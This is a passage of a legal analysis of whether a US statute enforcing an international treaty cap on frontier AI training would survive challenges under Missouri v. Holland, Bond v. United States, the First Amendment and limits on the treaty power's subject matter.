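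Defenders also point out that treaties are hard to make. The Articles of Confederation required nine of the thirteen states to agree. Ramsey explains that in the mid-1780s this rule let the southern states block a treaty with Spain that would have helped northern trade but given up American access to the Mississippi. The framers kept a supermajority rule, requiring the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Sloss argues that this rule protects the states before a treaty is made, so they don't need the power to obstruct it afterwards. The protection was stronger until 1913, when state legislatures still chose the senators, but 34 senators can still stop a treaty today.

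This argument applies only to Article II treaties. If the AI agreement were a congressional-executive agreement, the government could not cite the two-thirds vote as a reason to let Congress exceed its usual powers.

### The Bricker Amendment

Until the Supreme Court considered the matter again in 2014, the last major campaign against *Holland* had been in the early 1950s. The United Nations was drafting human rights treaties, and segregationists and other defenders of states' rights feared that the federal government would use them to override state law. Senator John Bricker of Ohio and leaders of the American Bar Association (ABA) sought a constitutional amendment. Between them, they wanted it to limit executive agreements, stop most treaties from taking effect domestically without an act of Congress, and overrule *Holland*.

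The proposal aimed at *Holland*, known as the "which clause", would have let a treaty become domestic law only through legislation "which" Congress could have enacted without the treaty. President Dwight Eisenhower called himself a supporter of states' rights, but he refused to accept the clause because it would take the country back to the Articles of Confederation and leave him with the impossible task of representing 48 governments. Bricker opposed the clause at first because he thought it would give the states something close to a veto over foreign policy, but he later endorsed it to keep the ABA's support.

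The version that failed by a single vote in 1954, which accounts of the campaign often mention, concerned international agreements other than treaties and would have left *Holland* in place. The Senate voted 60–31 for it, short of the required two thirds. A version that would have required legislation to give most treaties domestic effect lost 50–42. According to Sloss, the full Senate never voted on the which clause, because its supporters dropped it when they realized it would lose.

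The close vote is therefore poor evidence that *Holland* was nearly overturned. The fate of the "which clause" shows that even some politicians who distrusted treaties wanted to keep the rule, but it doesn't show that they read the Constitution correctly. Henkin observed that opponents of the amendment argued that Congress's own powers were too narrow to carry out ordinary treaties, even though most of them favored a strong national government. Bricker's side, which included many advocates of states' rights, insisted that those powers were broad enough.

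Bricker's supporters lost the vote but got much of what they wanted. Spiro (2008), in *Resurrecting Missouri v. Holland*, notes that Eisenhower agreed not to seek ratification of the human rights treaties, and that when the United States later joined some of them, the Senate attached conditions that protected state authority. Spiro adds that no treaty since the bird treaty appeared to have depended on *Holland*, and suggests that this long disuse may have deprived the decision of its force. That goes too far, because politicians cannot overrule the Supreme Court by declining to use a power. In *United States v. Rife* (2022), a federal appeals court held that Congress could carry out a treaty by punishing conduct abroad that its power over foreign commerce did not reach.

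### What the sample statute would need from *Holland*

Most of the sample statute would not need *Holland*. Even the bird law would not need it today, since Warshawsky (2024) concludes in *Federalism Constraints on the Treaty Power* that Congress could almost certainly protect valuable migratory birds under the commerce power. Sloss similarly argues, about chemical weapons, that nearly all toxic chemicals have some connection with interstate trade, so the treaty power adds authority over only the few that don't. For clause 1, the equivalent is the Ohio university with its unreleased model, which Congress would need the treaty to reach only if the Court narrows *Raich*.

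A treaty partner would still have good reason to insist that the ban cover the university. Sloss, who worked on arms control inspections for the federal government, explains why the chemical weapons treaty requires its members to prohibit private stockpiles. A government could seize and use one, and inspectors would have trouble proving that it had been private. Model weights pose the same problem, and an official could copy them in hours. The treaty also makes no exception for small quantities of prohibited chemicals, because a limit of zero is much easier to verify than any other. A compute cap is set above zero, so inspection would already be difficult, and an exemption for research would make it harder.

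As with clause 1, the commerce power lets Congress apply clause 3 to a company's weights, but applying it to the university's might require the treaty. Clause 4 could cover more noncommercial conduct than any other clause, since it would stop a professor from explaining a listed method to a colleague across the hall. If the Court held that the commerce power does not reach local, noncommercial acts, the government would probably need *Holland* to apply the clause to that conversation. Even then, it would have to overcome the professor's First Amendment claim. The government might also need the treaty to apply clause 5 to a university data center that runs only weather simulations. Clauses 2 and 6 raise other problems, since clause 2 is an exemption and clause 6 concerns who may set the cap.

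How much *Holland* helps would depend on the treaty's wording. In *Holland* itself, nobody disputed that the statute stayed within what the treaty required. The treaty behind the sample statute obliges its parties to prevent private frontier training, which directly supports clause 1. The support for clause 4 is weaker, unless the treaty also requires its parties to restrict training methods. Even defenders of *Holland* disagree about vague promises. According to Hollis's summary, *Missouri v. Holland's Second Holding* (Vázquez 2008) would let Congress exceed its other powers to carry out a treaty obligation but not an aspiration. On that view, a promise to "work toward" limits on AI would add nothing to Congress's power.

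If Congress extended clause 1 to state universities, Ohio could make Missouri's ownership argument on stronger facts, because a state does possess its own data center. Ohio would still face Holmes's other answer, that a state's control over something within its borders does not exclude federal authority.

Government lawyers would need *Holland* most if the Court had just narrowed *Raich*, but justices willing to narrow *Raich* might also be willing to overrule *Holland*. Justice Thomas dissented in *Raich* and joined an opinion in *Bond* that would have discarded the *Holland* rule.

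## The view that a treaty cannot enlarge the powers of Congress

Justice Scalia's opinion in *Bond* would have discarded the *Holland* rule. Its main argument came from *Executing the Treaty Power* (2005), by the legal scholar Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz.

As *Bond's Breaches* explains, *Holland* established that the United States may make treaties on matters outside Congress's enumerated powers, and that Congress may pass laws to carry out those treaties even if it could not otherwise have passed them. Rosenkranz disputes only the second point. On his view, the AI treaty could be valid and Congress might still lack the power to punish the Ohio university for training its model.

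### Making a treaty and keeping it

No clause of the Constitution expressly authorizes Congress to carry out treaties, so Holmes derived that power by combining two clauses. Article I lets Congress make laws "necessary and proper for carrying into Execution" the government's powers, and Article II gives the president the power "to make Treaties". Rosenkranz joins the two into one sentence and emphasizes the verb "make". On his reading, Congress may pass laws that help the president make treaties, for example by paying for an envoy's voyage, research into whether a treaty is wise, or spying to help the negotiators. But the president has finished making a treaty once it exists, and performing it is a separate act.

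Rosenkranz finds the same distinction in *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989), where the Supreme Court held that a statutory right "to make" contracts did not cover the parties' conduct after the contract was made, including breaking it. Rosenkranz also argues that a treaty is the product of a power, not a power itself. Nobody thinks that Congress may pass any law that would help one of its earlier statutes succeed. If it could, the government in *Lopez* might have defended the ban on guns near schools as a way to protect federal spending on education.

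The same argument would shrink other powers of Congress. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall observed that Congress has finished using its power to "establish" post offices once it has established them. Yet everyone accepted that Congress could also carry the mail and punish people who steal it. David Golove and Martin Lederman warn in Just Security that the Rosenkranz reading would cast doubt on a large share of federal statutes. They also cite *Neely v. Henkel* (1901), in which a unanimous Court said that Congress may pass laws to give effect to any term that can properly appear in a treaty. Rosenkranz answers that the Court gave no reasons for this statement and did not need it to decide the case.

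A defender of *Holland* can accept the emphasis on "make" by extending Sloss's point about trust, since a law that carries out one treaty helps the president make the next. Rosenkranz thinks this reasoning would justify almost any law. If France refused to negotiate until the United States banned guns near schools, the ban would help the president make treaties with France, but surely a French demand could not give Congress the power to enact it. The example is less damaging than it looks, because the United States has not agreed to anything. Under *Holland*, Congress gains power only after the president and two thirds of the Senate have accepted an obligation. France could ask for the same ban in a treaty, but then the objection is about how much power *Holland* gives Congress.

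### The words "enforce treaties"

The best historical argument for *Holland* used to come from a note in Henkin's treatise on foreign relations law. According to Henkin, the Necessary and Proper Clause originally included a power to "enforce treaties", and the drafters of 1787 struck the words as superfluous. If so, they must have thought the finished clause already covered treaties. A federal appeals court cited the note in 1998 when it upheld a law against hostage taking.

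Rosenkranz checked the convention's records and found that the words "enforce treaties" came from the militia clause, not the Necessary and Proper Clause. On August 6, the draft list of Congress's powers had eighteen items. The seventeenth let Congress call out the militia to enforce treaties, among other things, and the eighteenth was the Necessary and Proper Clause. On August 18, the delegates inserted a new item higher up, which made the militia clause number eighteen. Five days later, Gouverneur Morris moved to strike "enforce treaties" from the eighteenth clause, so his motion concerned the militia power.

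Rosenkranz is right about this, but the discovery only removes an argument for *Holland*. It doesn't show the drafters wanted to deny Congress the power. *The Treaty Problem* (2019), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, offers a different historical defense. In the 1780s a country could lawfully go to war over a broken treaty, and the laws of neutrality would have kept America's friends from helping. The framers therefore wanted the national government to be able to make the states comply, and they relied on the two-thirds vote to prevent abuse rather than limiting the subjects of treaties. Like Sloss's history, this better explains why treaties override state law than why they would enlarge Congress's powers.

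### Powers that grow and shrink

Article I gives Congress the legislative powers "herein granted", which Rosenkranz takes to mean that the list of powers is fixed. Under Article III, by contrast, the judicial power "shall extend" to cases arising under treaties, so a new treaty adds to the cases that courts can hear. If a treaty could also add to Congress's powers, and treaties may deal with any subject, the president, the Senate and one willing foreign government could give Congress power over almost anything without the constitutional amendment normally required.

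The article imagines a treaty in which the United States promises to regulate family law in whatever way best protects the family. Senators could approve it without agreeing on any rule about divorce, as long as they wanted Congress to have power over the subject. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars, suggests that a sole executive agreement could have the same effect. If so, the president could enlarge Congress's powers without the Senate's consent.

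*Holland*'s defenders answer that a treaty does not enlarge Congress's powers. The Constitution gave Congress the power to carry out treaties from the start, and a treaty only supplies an occasion to use it, as in Henkin's comparison with war. Rosenkranz concedes that the Constitution lists this power but objects that politicians can expand no other power at will. The example of war weakens that claim, since Congress itself can declare war. *Congress's Limited Power to Enforce Treaties* takes a middle position, accepting that Congress can enforce treaties but arguing that limits on the power keep it from threatening the states. A court could distrust the family-law treaty because it promises so little. The promise behind the sample statute is much more definite, and the United States would get a valuable Chinese ban in return.

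Rosenkranz also concedes that a self-executing treaty may go beyond Congress's enumerated powers, which weakens the case. The president and the Senate could therefore write a complete family code into a treaty, and it would bind Americans without any vote in the House. Rosenkranz replies that they would rarely be tempted, because two thirds of the senators would have to agree on every detail and the result would be hard to change. That is probably true, but a rule meant to protect the states would still leave them exposed to the president and the Senate, while taking power from the House, the only chamber that represents voters by population.

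Golove also objects that the United States could make promises it had no power to keep. Rosenkranz accepts this and lists ways to keep such promises besides a self-executing treaty. The federal government could rely on the states, as Canada relies on its provinces when a treaty concerns provincial matters, and could offer them money to cooperate. It could also seek a constitutional amendment. In the 1803 debate over the Louisiana Purchase, Senator Wilson Cary Nicholas said an amendment would be the proper course if Congress lacked the power to carry out the treaty's promise to admit the territory's inhabitants to the Union.

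Neither state legislation nor a constitutional amendment is well suited to carrying out an AI treaty. Texas might prefer to keep its data centers running, and an amendment needs the approval of 38 states. China would be unwise to stop training frontier models in exchange for a US promise to try to secure either one.

The last step of the argument concerns treaties that end. If the president withdraws from a treaty that a statute depends on, the statute might remain valid even though Congress could no longer enact it, or it might immediately become unconstitutional. Rosenkranz finds both results absurd. In the second case, the president alone, or a foreign government that withdrew, could in effect repeal an act of Congress.

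They are strange, but courts have accepted something similar. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), another Holmes opinion, the Supreme Court said that a law justified by an emergency could cease to operate when the emergency ended. Congress could also avoid the puzzle by stating in the statute that the parts resting only on the treaty expire with it. In the sample statute, those parts might include the ban as it applies to the university, while the ban on commercial training would continue under the commerce power.

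### Carol Anne Bond

Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, was delighted when her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, announced that she was pregnant. Then Bond learned that her husband was the father. According to Kloster (2013), in the Heritage Foundation's *Bond v. United States*, Bond stole an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and ordered another toxic chemical over the internet. She tried to poison Haynes at least 24 times over several months by spreading the chemicals on Haynes's front door, car and mailbox. Haynes suffered only a minor burn, which she treated with water.

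Postal inspectors investigated, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. The weapons charge came from the 1998 law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty. That law covers any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, unless its owner has a peaceful purpose such as research or farming. Bond pleaded guilty but kept the right to argue that Congress had no power to punish what she did.

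The case went to the Supreme Court twice. In 2011 the justices unanimously held that Bond could bring a Tenth Amendment challenge herself, without waiting for Pennsylvania to do so. An AI company or a university could therefore make the same argument against the sample statute, even if its own state supported the ban. The Third Circuit then applied *Holland* and upheld the conviction, asking only whether the law was rationally related to a valid treaty. Since the government had given up its commerce power argument, it seemed the Supreme Court would have to decide whether *Holland* was right.

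The Supreme Court avoided the constitutional question. All nine justices ruled for Bond in June 2014, but Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held only that the 1998 law did not cover her conduct. The federal government usually leaves ordinary assaults to the states, and Roberts thought the law's definition improbably broad for a statute that came from a treaty about chemical warfare and terrorism. He saw nothing in the treaty that required Washington to "reach into the kitchen cupboard", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says*. In such a case, judges can insist on "a clear indication" that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes, according to *Bond Dissolves With Federalism* (Blackman, 2014), and the Court found no such indication.

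This reading resolved the case, so the majority did not need to decide whether Congress had the power to punish Bond. Courts generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds. The majority therefore left *Holland* in place without endorsing it.

Scalia thought the majority had pretended that a clear law was ambiguous to avoid deciding whether Congress had the power to enact it. In his view, the definition plainly covered Bond's chemicals, so the Court had to answer that question. He dismissed Holmes's sentence about the statute as an unreasoned assertion and adopted the distinction between making a treaty and carrying it out. Otherwise, he wrote, the government could undo *Lopez* by agreeing with Latvia that neither country would allow guns near schools.

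Rosenkranz (2014), who had helped write a brief urging this result, called Scalia's opinion "a masterpiece". *Bond Court's Institutional Truce* (2014) complains that Scalia did not try to address the historical evidence on the other side. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, points out that only Thomas joined the whole opinion. Justice Samuel Alito joined the part about the statute's wording but not the part that rejected *Holland*. He and Thomas preferred limits on the subjects of treaties, which would raise a separate problem for an AI agreement.

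### Clear wording in the sample statute

Most of clause 1 would probably pass the *Bond* test as written. A training run that costs tens of millions of dollars looks nothing like a local assault, and states have no long tradition of policing such runs. A number is also harder to misread than a phrase like "chemical weapon".

But the clause counts all the training a model has ever received. If a graduate student downloads a model already above the cap and spends an afternoon adjusting it on a rented chip, the total exceeds 10^25 operations, so on a literal reading the student has committed a felony. A judge might well doubt that Congress meant this. Clause 3 has the same weakness, because "whoever holds the weights" could be a hobbyist with an old file. Clause 4 has it too, as applied to the professor's conversation across the hall.

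Drafters who want to cover these people should say so. They could state in the statute that it applies to noncommercial training and to acts entirely within one state, and explain why an exception would defeat the treaty. If they don't want to cover the student, they should set a minimum for new training on an existing model, as the draft from If Anyone Builds It does.

The drawback of clear wording is that a court can no longer avoid the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly, as the majority did in *Bond*. If the statute plainly covers the professor, the court has to decide whether Congress has power over the conversation. Lawyers who doubt that *Holland* would survive a challenge might prefer to leave the statute's outer limits vague, though people facing prison would have good reason to object.

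### Lower courts since 2014

Federal appeals courts have treated *Bond* as a ruling about one statute and *Holland* as binding. In *United States v. Fries* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld a conviction under the chemical weapons law at issue in *Bond*. Todd Fries had released a cloud of chlorine gas at a home in Arizona, and neighbors had to evacuate. The court thought this was much closer to what Congress intended the law to cover than Bond's act of putting chemicals on a doorknob.

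In two later cases, courts relied on the treaty power itself. Joseph Park, an American living in Vietnam, was accused of sexually abusing a child there. In *United States v. Park* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that Congress could punish such acts by Americans abroad because the law was rationally related to a treaty against the sexual exploitation of children. In *United States v. Rife* (2022), the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction of Micky Rife, who had abused children while teaching in Cambodia. The court considered his crimes noncommercial and held that the foreign commerce power did not reach them, but it upheld the conviction because of the same treaty.

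These two decisions are the best recent evidence that *Holland* still matters in practice. They help the government less than they appear to, because no American state normally polices crimes in Vietnam or Cambodia. A court could follow both decisions and still hesitate to let Congress rely on a treaty to regulate a university in Ohio.

The Supreme Court has also repeated *Holland*'s rule without testing it. *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023) was a challenge to a federal law on the custody and adoption of Native American children. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion listed treaties among the sources of Congress's power over Indian affairs and noted that the Court had "asserted" that treaties can let Congress deal with matters it otherwise could not. This was a weak endorsement, and the decision did not depend on it. Still, seven justices joined the opinion, including four appointed after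 *Bond*, and none of them wrote separately to say that *Holland* was wrong.

### What the ban would lose

The commerce power already covers almost all of clause 1. A ruling against *Holland* would therefore affect the cap only if the Court also narrowed *Raich*, and then only for people who train without any commercial purpose.

Congress could reach many of those people in other ways. The university has to buy or rent its chips, and Congress could forbid sales and rentals across state lines unless the customer agrees to stay below the cap. Congress may also attach conditions to federal money, so it could refuse research grants to universities that exceed the cap. Someone who already owned enough chips and took no federal money could still avoid both restrictions. Few people fit that description, but if even one of them trained a frontier model, the United States would break its promise to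 prevent all private frontier training.

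## The view that building AI models is protected expression

Even if Congress has the power to ban frontier training everywhere, including at the Ohio university, the First Amendment could defeat the ban. People who take this view treat an AI company as a kind of publisher. They say the company makes editorial choices when it builds a model and the public has a right to read the model's output. They also compare a limit on computing power to a limit on newsprint. Most of them were writing about other AI laws, particularly laws about chatbot responses, so a company challenging the sample statute would have to extend their arguments to its limit on computing power.

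### Editorial choices

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. A majority of the Supreme Court explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and ranks posts for a feed, much as a newspaper editor does, even though other people wrote the posts. The Court sent the cases back without finally deciding whether the laws were valid, because the lower courts had not properly analyzed the facial challenges. The passage on editorial choice was therefore not strictly necessary to the ruling, as Barthold (2026) concedes in *AI + 1A*, but the majority wrote it to guide the lower courts.

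Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, applies the same reasoning to AI. A company chooses the text a model learns from, sets the training goals and decides what the model should refuse to do. These choices affect the opinions in the model's output. In early 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, and the public blamed Google, which soon changed the system. Barthold concludes that people already regard a model's output as the expression of the company behind it. The episode is weaker evidence than Barthold suggests, because people also blame companies for product defects that express nothing, such as bad brakes in a car.

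*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes the argument that comes closest to attacking a compute cap. Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, separates a model's weights from the algorithms that use them. Algorithms are instructions, and courts have usually let governments regulate the spread of instructions if the law passes intermediate scrutiny. The weights, by contrast, are data that represent a huge body of human writing. That writing is speech, and so is the editorial judgment used to select it. The selection affects the model's answers, so a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. Paradis therefore thinks the model deserves at least as much protection as the writing and editorial judgment that went into it.

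On this view, a law that limits the size of a language model resembles a law that limits the resolution of a picture, and must pass strict scrutiny. Paradis applies the argument only to language models, not to a model of protein folding, and notes that the government has sometimes met this standard in national security cases. The argument is weakest in moving from the ingredients to the finished model. Critics including Peter Salib and Alan Rozenshtein object that no person writes the weights or can read them. Paradis replies that nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either.

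Another argument relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer, Lorie Smith, to make wedding websites for gay couples, because that would compel her to create expression she disagreed with. Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* applies the case to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted models that would assist with any lawful surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long written statement of values that it calls a constitution. Özden argues that writing this document is plainly speech, and that training a model on it is also expressive because researchers must keep judging how well the model has absorbed the values. On this view, the model's weights are the finished expressive work, as the website was for Smith.

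This helps less against clause 1 of the sample statute, which limits training and does not require a company to put any message into its model. The two sides in *303 Creative* had also agreed that Smith's websites were expressive, but the government would dispute that a model is. Clause 3, which makes a company destroy its weights in front of federal officers, is more vulnerable. If the weights are an expressive work, the clause resembles a law that makes a novelist burn a manuscript.

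### The right to receive information

Another argument for protection rests on the rights of readers, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone at an AI company is speaking. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a law violated a reader's rights by letting the Postal Service hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Barthold cites this and several similar cases to show that Americans may receive ideas from any source, including a machine.

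Barthold reasons that a burden on an AI company also falls on the people who use its models. The government might argue in response that readers have a right only to whatever remains after it has regulated the companies. Barthold answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what the books contained. A cautious bookseller would have stocked only the books he had checked, leaving his customers with less to read.

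This is a good argument against clause 3, because people who already use a model above the cap would lose it within 90 days. It is weaker against clause 1, because the *Peking Review* was already in the mail and the books in *Smith* were already in print, while a model that has not been trained has produced no output to read. If the right covered information that does not exist yet, it would threaten any law that stops people from finding things out, including limits on medical experiments.

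Clause 2 strengthens the readers' argument because it would leave the most capable models with a single government-owned developer. Barthold compares a government-controlled language model to a Soviet library, except that officials could rewrite the model quickly and silently. Özden imagines a "Patriotic AI Act" that requires every model to support the administration's policies. Neither was discussing an international developer, but anyone who distrusted such a developer's answers could turn only to less capable models. The government would point out that other developers could still build weaker models that express any opinion they liked. A skeptic could answer that letting everyone else print pamphlets would not make a newspaper monopoly any more acceptable.

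### Ink, paper and computing power

The Constitution also limits how governments may treat the materials that speakers need. Minnesota once taxed the ink and paper publishers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. Only a few newspapers had to pay, and the publisher of the Minneapolis *Star* and *Tribune* paid about two thirds of the total. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the tax because it singled out the press for special treatment and, within the press, a small group of newspapers. The Court did so even though it saw no evidence that the state had meant to punish the press.

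An AI company could describe clause 1 in much the same way. A language model needs computing power roughly as a newspaper needs ink and paper, and the cap affects only a few companies. The cap is also harsher than a tax, since a company can't pay to exceed it. But the Court also said that newspapers must obey economic regulations that apply to everyone. Clause 1 covers weather and protein models as well as chatbots, so the government would compare it to a general limit on electricity use. A company would reply that most models near the cap produce text or images, and that a court should consider whom a law affects in practice.

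Some people extend this argument about tools to a general "right to compute". Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* considers a government ban on training or using models above a certain size, which is close to the ban at issue here. The essay separates computation that serves expression from computation that does not. A driverless car's software only steers the car, so a law about how such cars operate raises no First Amendment problem. The artist Refik Anadol, however, used AI to make a work that filled a wall of New York's Museum of Modern Art. The essay does not settle whether a limit on models would affect expression only incidentally. Supporters could say that the limit targets computation and that any effect on artists is incidental. Opponents could answer that the effect is not incidental, because producing prose, images and music is one of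 the main uses of these models.

Montana wrote the idea into law in 2025. Its Right to Compute Act requires government restrictions on the private ownership or use of computing resources for lawful purposes to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is the language of strict scrutiny. The act could prevent Montana's own agencies from imposing a compute cap, but it would not protect a Montana data center from the sample statute, because valid federal law overrides state law and training above the cap would no longer be a lawful purpose. A challenger could use the act mainly as evidence that some legislators regard computing as a matter of free expression, but federal courts give such evidence little weight.

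### The first rulings on AI and speech

Courts have begun to hear First Amendment arguments from AI companies, but the main rulings so far concern what chatbots write, what companies must disclose and what images users may make. None decided whether a government may ban training.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. The chatbot imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones* and, in their last conversation, had urged him to come home to it. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She relied partly on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when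 a company leaves decisions about content to AI. Conway did not hold that chatbot output can never be speech, and the case later settled. Barthold thinks the ruling is plainly wrong and argues that some human choice anywhere in the process should be enough for the output to count as speech, comparing it to the work of Jackson Pollock, who did not know where every drop of paint would fall.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has brought the case that comes closest to training. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models, covering such matters as who owned the data and whether copyright protects any of it. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech, among other constitutional claims. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against it while the case went on, and Judge Jesus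 Bernal denied the request on March 4, 2026.

Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between products. He therefore applied a form of intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, point out that this test was more demanding than the one courts have traditionally applied to factual disclosures by businesses. The state won at this early stage, but the ruling did not establish that the law is valid.

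xAI had also argued that California was indirectly trying to influence what its models say. Bernal saw nothing in the law that suggested a plan to censor models because of their training data. He therefore had no need to decide whether choosing the data is itself protected expression, which is the question that matters most for the editorial argument.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group, supports California in a brief on the ground that accurate information about products helps the public (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*). If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny, AI companies would gain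 a useful precedent on compelled disclosure, but they would still have to explain why it extends to a limit on computation.

Tech Jack Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* reports that xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over its AI Act, partly on First Amendment grounds. The act aims to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. The complaint shows that xAI will use the First Amendment against several kinds of AI law, but not that courts will accept the argument.

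xAI has had some success in a third suit, against a Minnesota law that prohibits developers from letting users turn photographs of identifiable people into realistic nude images. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) quotes xAI's complaint, which argues that the law restricts the tools of speech as well as speech itself. A district judge refused to block the law in September 2026, citing xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold on October 2 during the appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether the court accepted any part of xAI's argument. Even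 a full victory for xAI might not help a challenge to clause 1, because Minnesota's law depends on what an image shows, while the cap applies regardless of what a model produces.

### What a challenger to the cap must show

A law is *content-based* if it applies to speech because of its subject or message, and *content-neutral* if it does not. A ban on songs about war is content-based, while a limit on the volume of outdoor concerts is content-neutral. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral ones. Clause 1 looks content-neutral because it limits the number of operations, and a company could train a socialist model, a libertarian model or a weather model within that limit.

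Two of the three writers who make the editorial argument concede much of this point. Özden says that compute thresholds are content-neutral and would get only rational-basis review, or intermediate scrutiny if a company could comply only by retraining its model's values. Barthold accepts that a state may regulate an AI company's energy use, which is close to regulating its computation. Only Paradis argues directly that a law regulating the size of language models must face strict scrutiny.

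To defeat the cap, a company would first have to persuade a court that the cap restricts expression and not just an industrial process that comes before it. The company could argue that training itself is expressive, or that nobody can produce certain protected speech without training. The court would then have to apply intermediate or strict scrutiny and find that the government's reasons for the cap fail that test.

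The company would also have to explain what it could express with a larger model but not with a smaller one. It might argue that a more capable model writes better and answers harder questions, so the cap limits the quality of speech even though it bans no opinion. But the government wants to limit that same capability because it fears what the model could do, so a court would have to decide how much of the capability is speech.

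## Whether frontier AI is a proper subject for a treaty

*Missouri v. Holland* helps the government only if the treaty is valid. A challenger could therefore accept *Holland* and argue that the Constitution doesn't let the United States make a treaty about what Americans do with their own computers. If that argument succeeded, the government would have to defend the whole sample statute under Congress's other powers.

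The Constitution does not specify what treaties may be about, and judges and scholars have proposed several tests. An agreement on frontier training would probably pass all of them except Justice Thomas's, under which the result is uncertain.

### Treaties on any subject

The broadest view is that a treaty may deal with anything as long as it violates none of the Constitution's prohibitions. The legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash defends this view in *The Boundless Treaty Power Within a Bounded Constitution* (2015), though reluctantly, because he would prefer to leave some matters to the states alone. The Constitution's text gives him some support, because the framers dropped the Articles of Confederation's restrictions on commercial treaties, which had barred any treaty that stopped a state from banning imports.

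The third Restatement (1987) takes the same position, which still leaves a few limits. In *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890), the Supreme Court said that a treaty could not authorize what the Constitution forbids, change the character of the federal or a state government, or give away a state's territory without its consent. A judge would apply this test by comparing the treaty with the Constitution and would not need evidence about AI. A compute cap would pass unless it violated a right such as free speech.

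Hollis (2025), in *The Original Meaning of Treaties*, argues that lawyers in 1789 used the word "treaties" for one of several kinds of compact, in which sovereigns made commitments they had yet to carry out. A mutual promise to prevent private frontier training easily fits that definition, since the parties would have to keep carrying it out for years.

### Matters of international concern

In 1929, the year before he became chief justice, former secretary of state Charles Evans Hughes gave the best-known statement of a limit on what treaties may cover. He told the American Society of International Law that the treaty power exists to deal with foreign nations on "matters of international concern". He assumed that the president and the Senate should not use it for matters unrelated to such concerns. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said much the same in 1955 to senators who were considering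 a later version of the Bricker Amendment. The second Restatement (1965) adopted the limit as a rule, and the third dropped it.

Hollis recounts in *An Intersubjective Treaty Power* that critics considered the "international concern" test useless because almost any issue can now plausibly be called international. This complaint is fair if "concern" means only that other governments care. Warshawsky suggests asking how international the problem is, whatever the law's subject. A judge would then look for evidence that a model trained in the United States could do harm in China, and that neither country could prevent such harm alone.

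The government would have plenty of evidence that frontier AI affects other countries. Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights can carry them across a border, and people can use a model in one country to attack computers in another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese models can harm Americans this way, American models can also harm people in China.

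### Justice Thomas's test

Justice Thomas proposed a narrower limit in his concurrence in *Bond*. He argued that treaties may arrange "intercourse" with other nations, meaning dealings such as trade, war and diplomacy, but may not regulate purely domestic affairs. Justice Scalia joined the whole opinion and Justice Alito joined most of it.

The evidence for this test is historical. European treatises that the framers knew described treaties about peace, alliances, trade and passage for armies. U.S. treaties under the Articles of Confederation changed rights inside the country only for foreigners and their property. The Jay Treaty let British subjects hold American land but did not change the rules for Americans. When the House debated that treaty in 1796, Representative James Hillhouse of Connecticut said that laws governing only American citizens were wholly beyond the treaty power, because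 no foreign nation had any interest in them. He compared a treaty on such a matter to a contract in which two people agree to control a third.

Clause 1 looks like the kind of law Hillhouse meant, since it governs what Americans may do in their own country with equipment they own. Thomas also pointed out that the government's brief in *Holland* defended a treaty on migrating birds but expressly left open whether a treaty could protect game that never leaves the country. The Ohio university's model, locked on one server, seems closer to that game than to the migrating birds.

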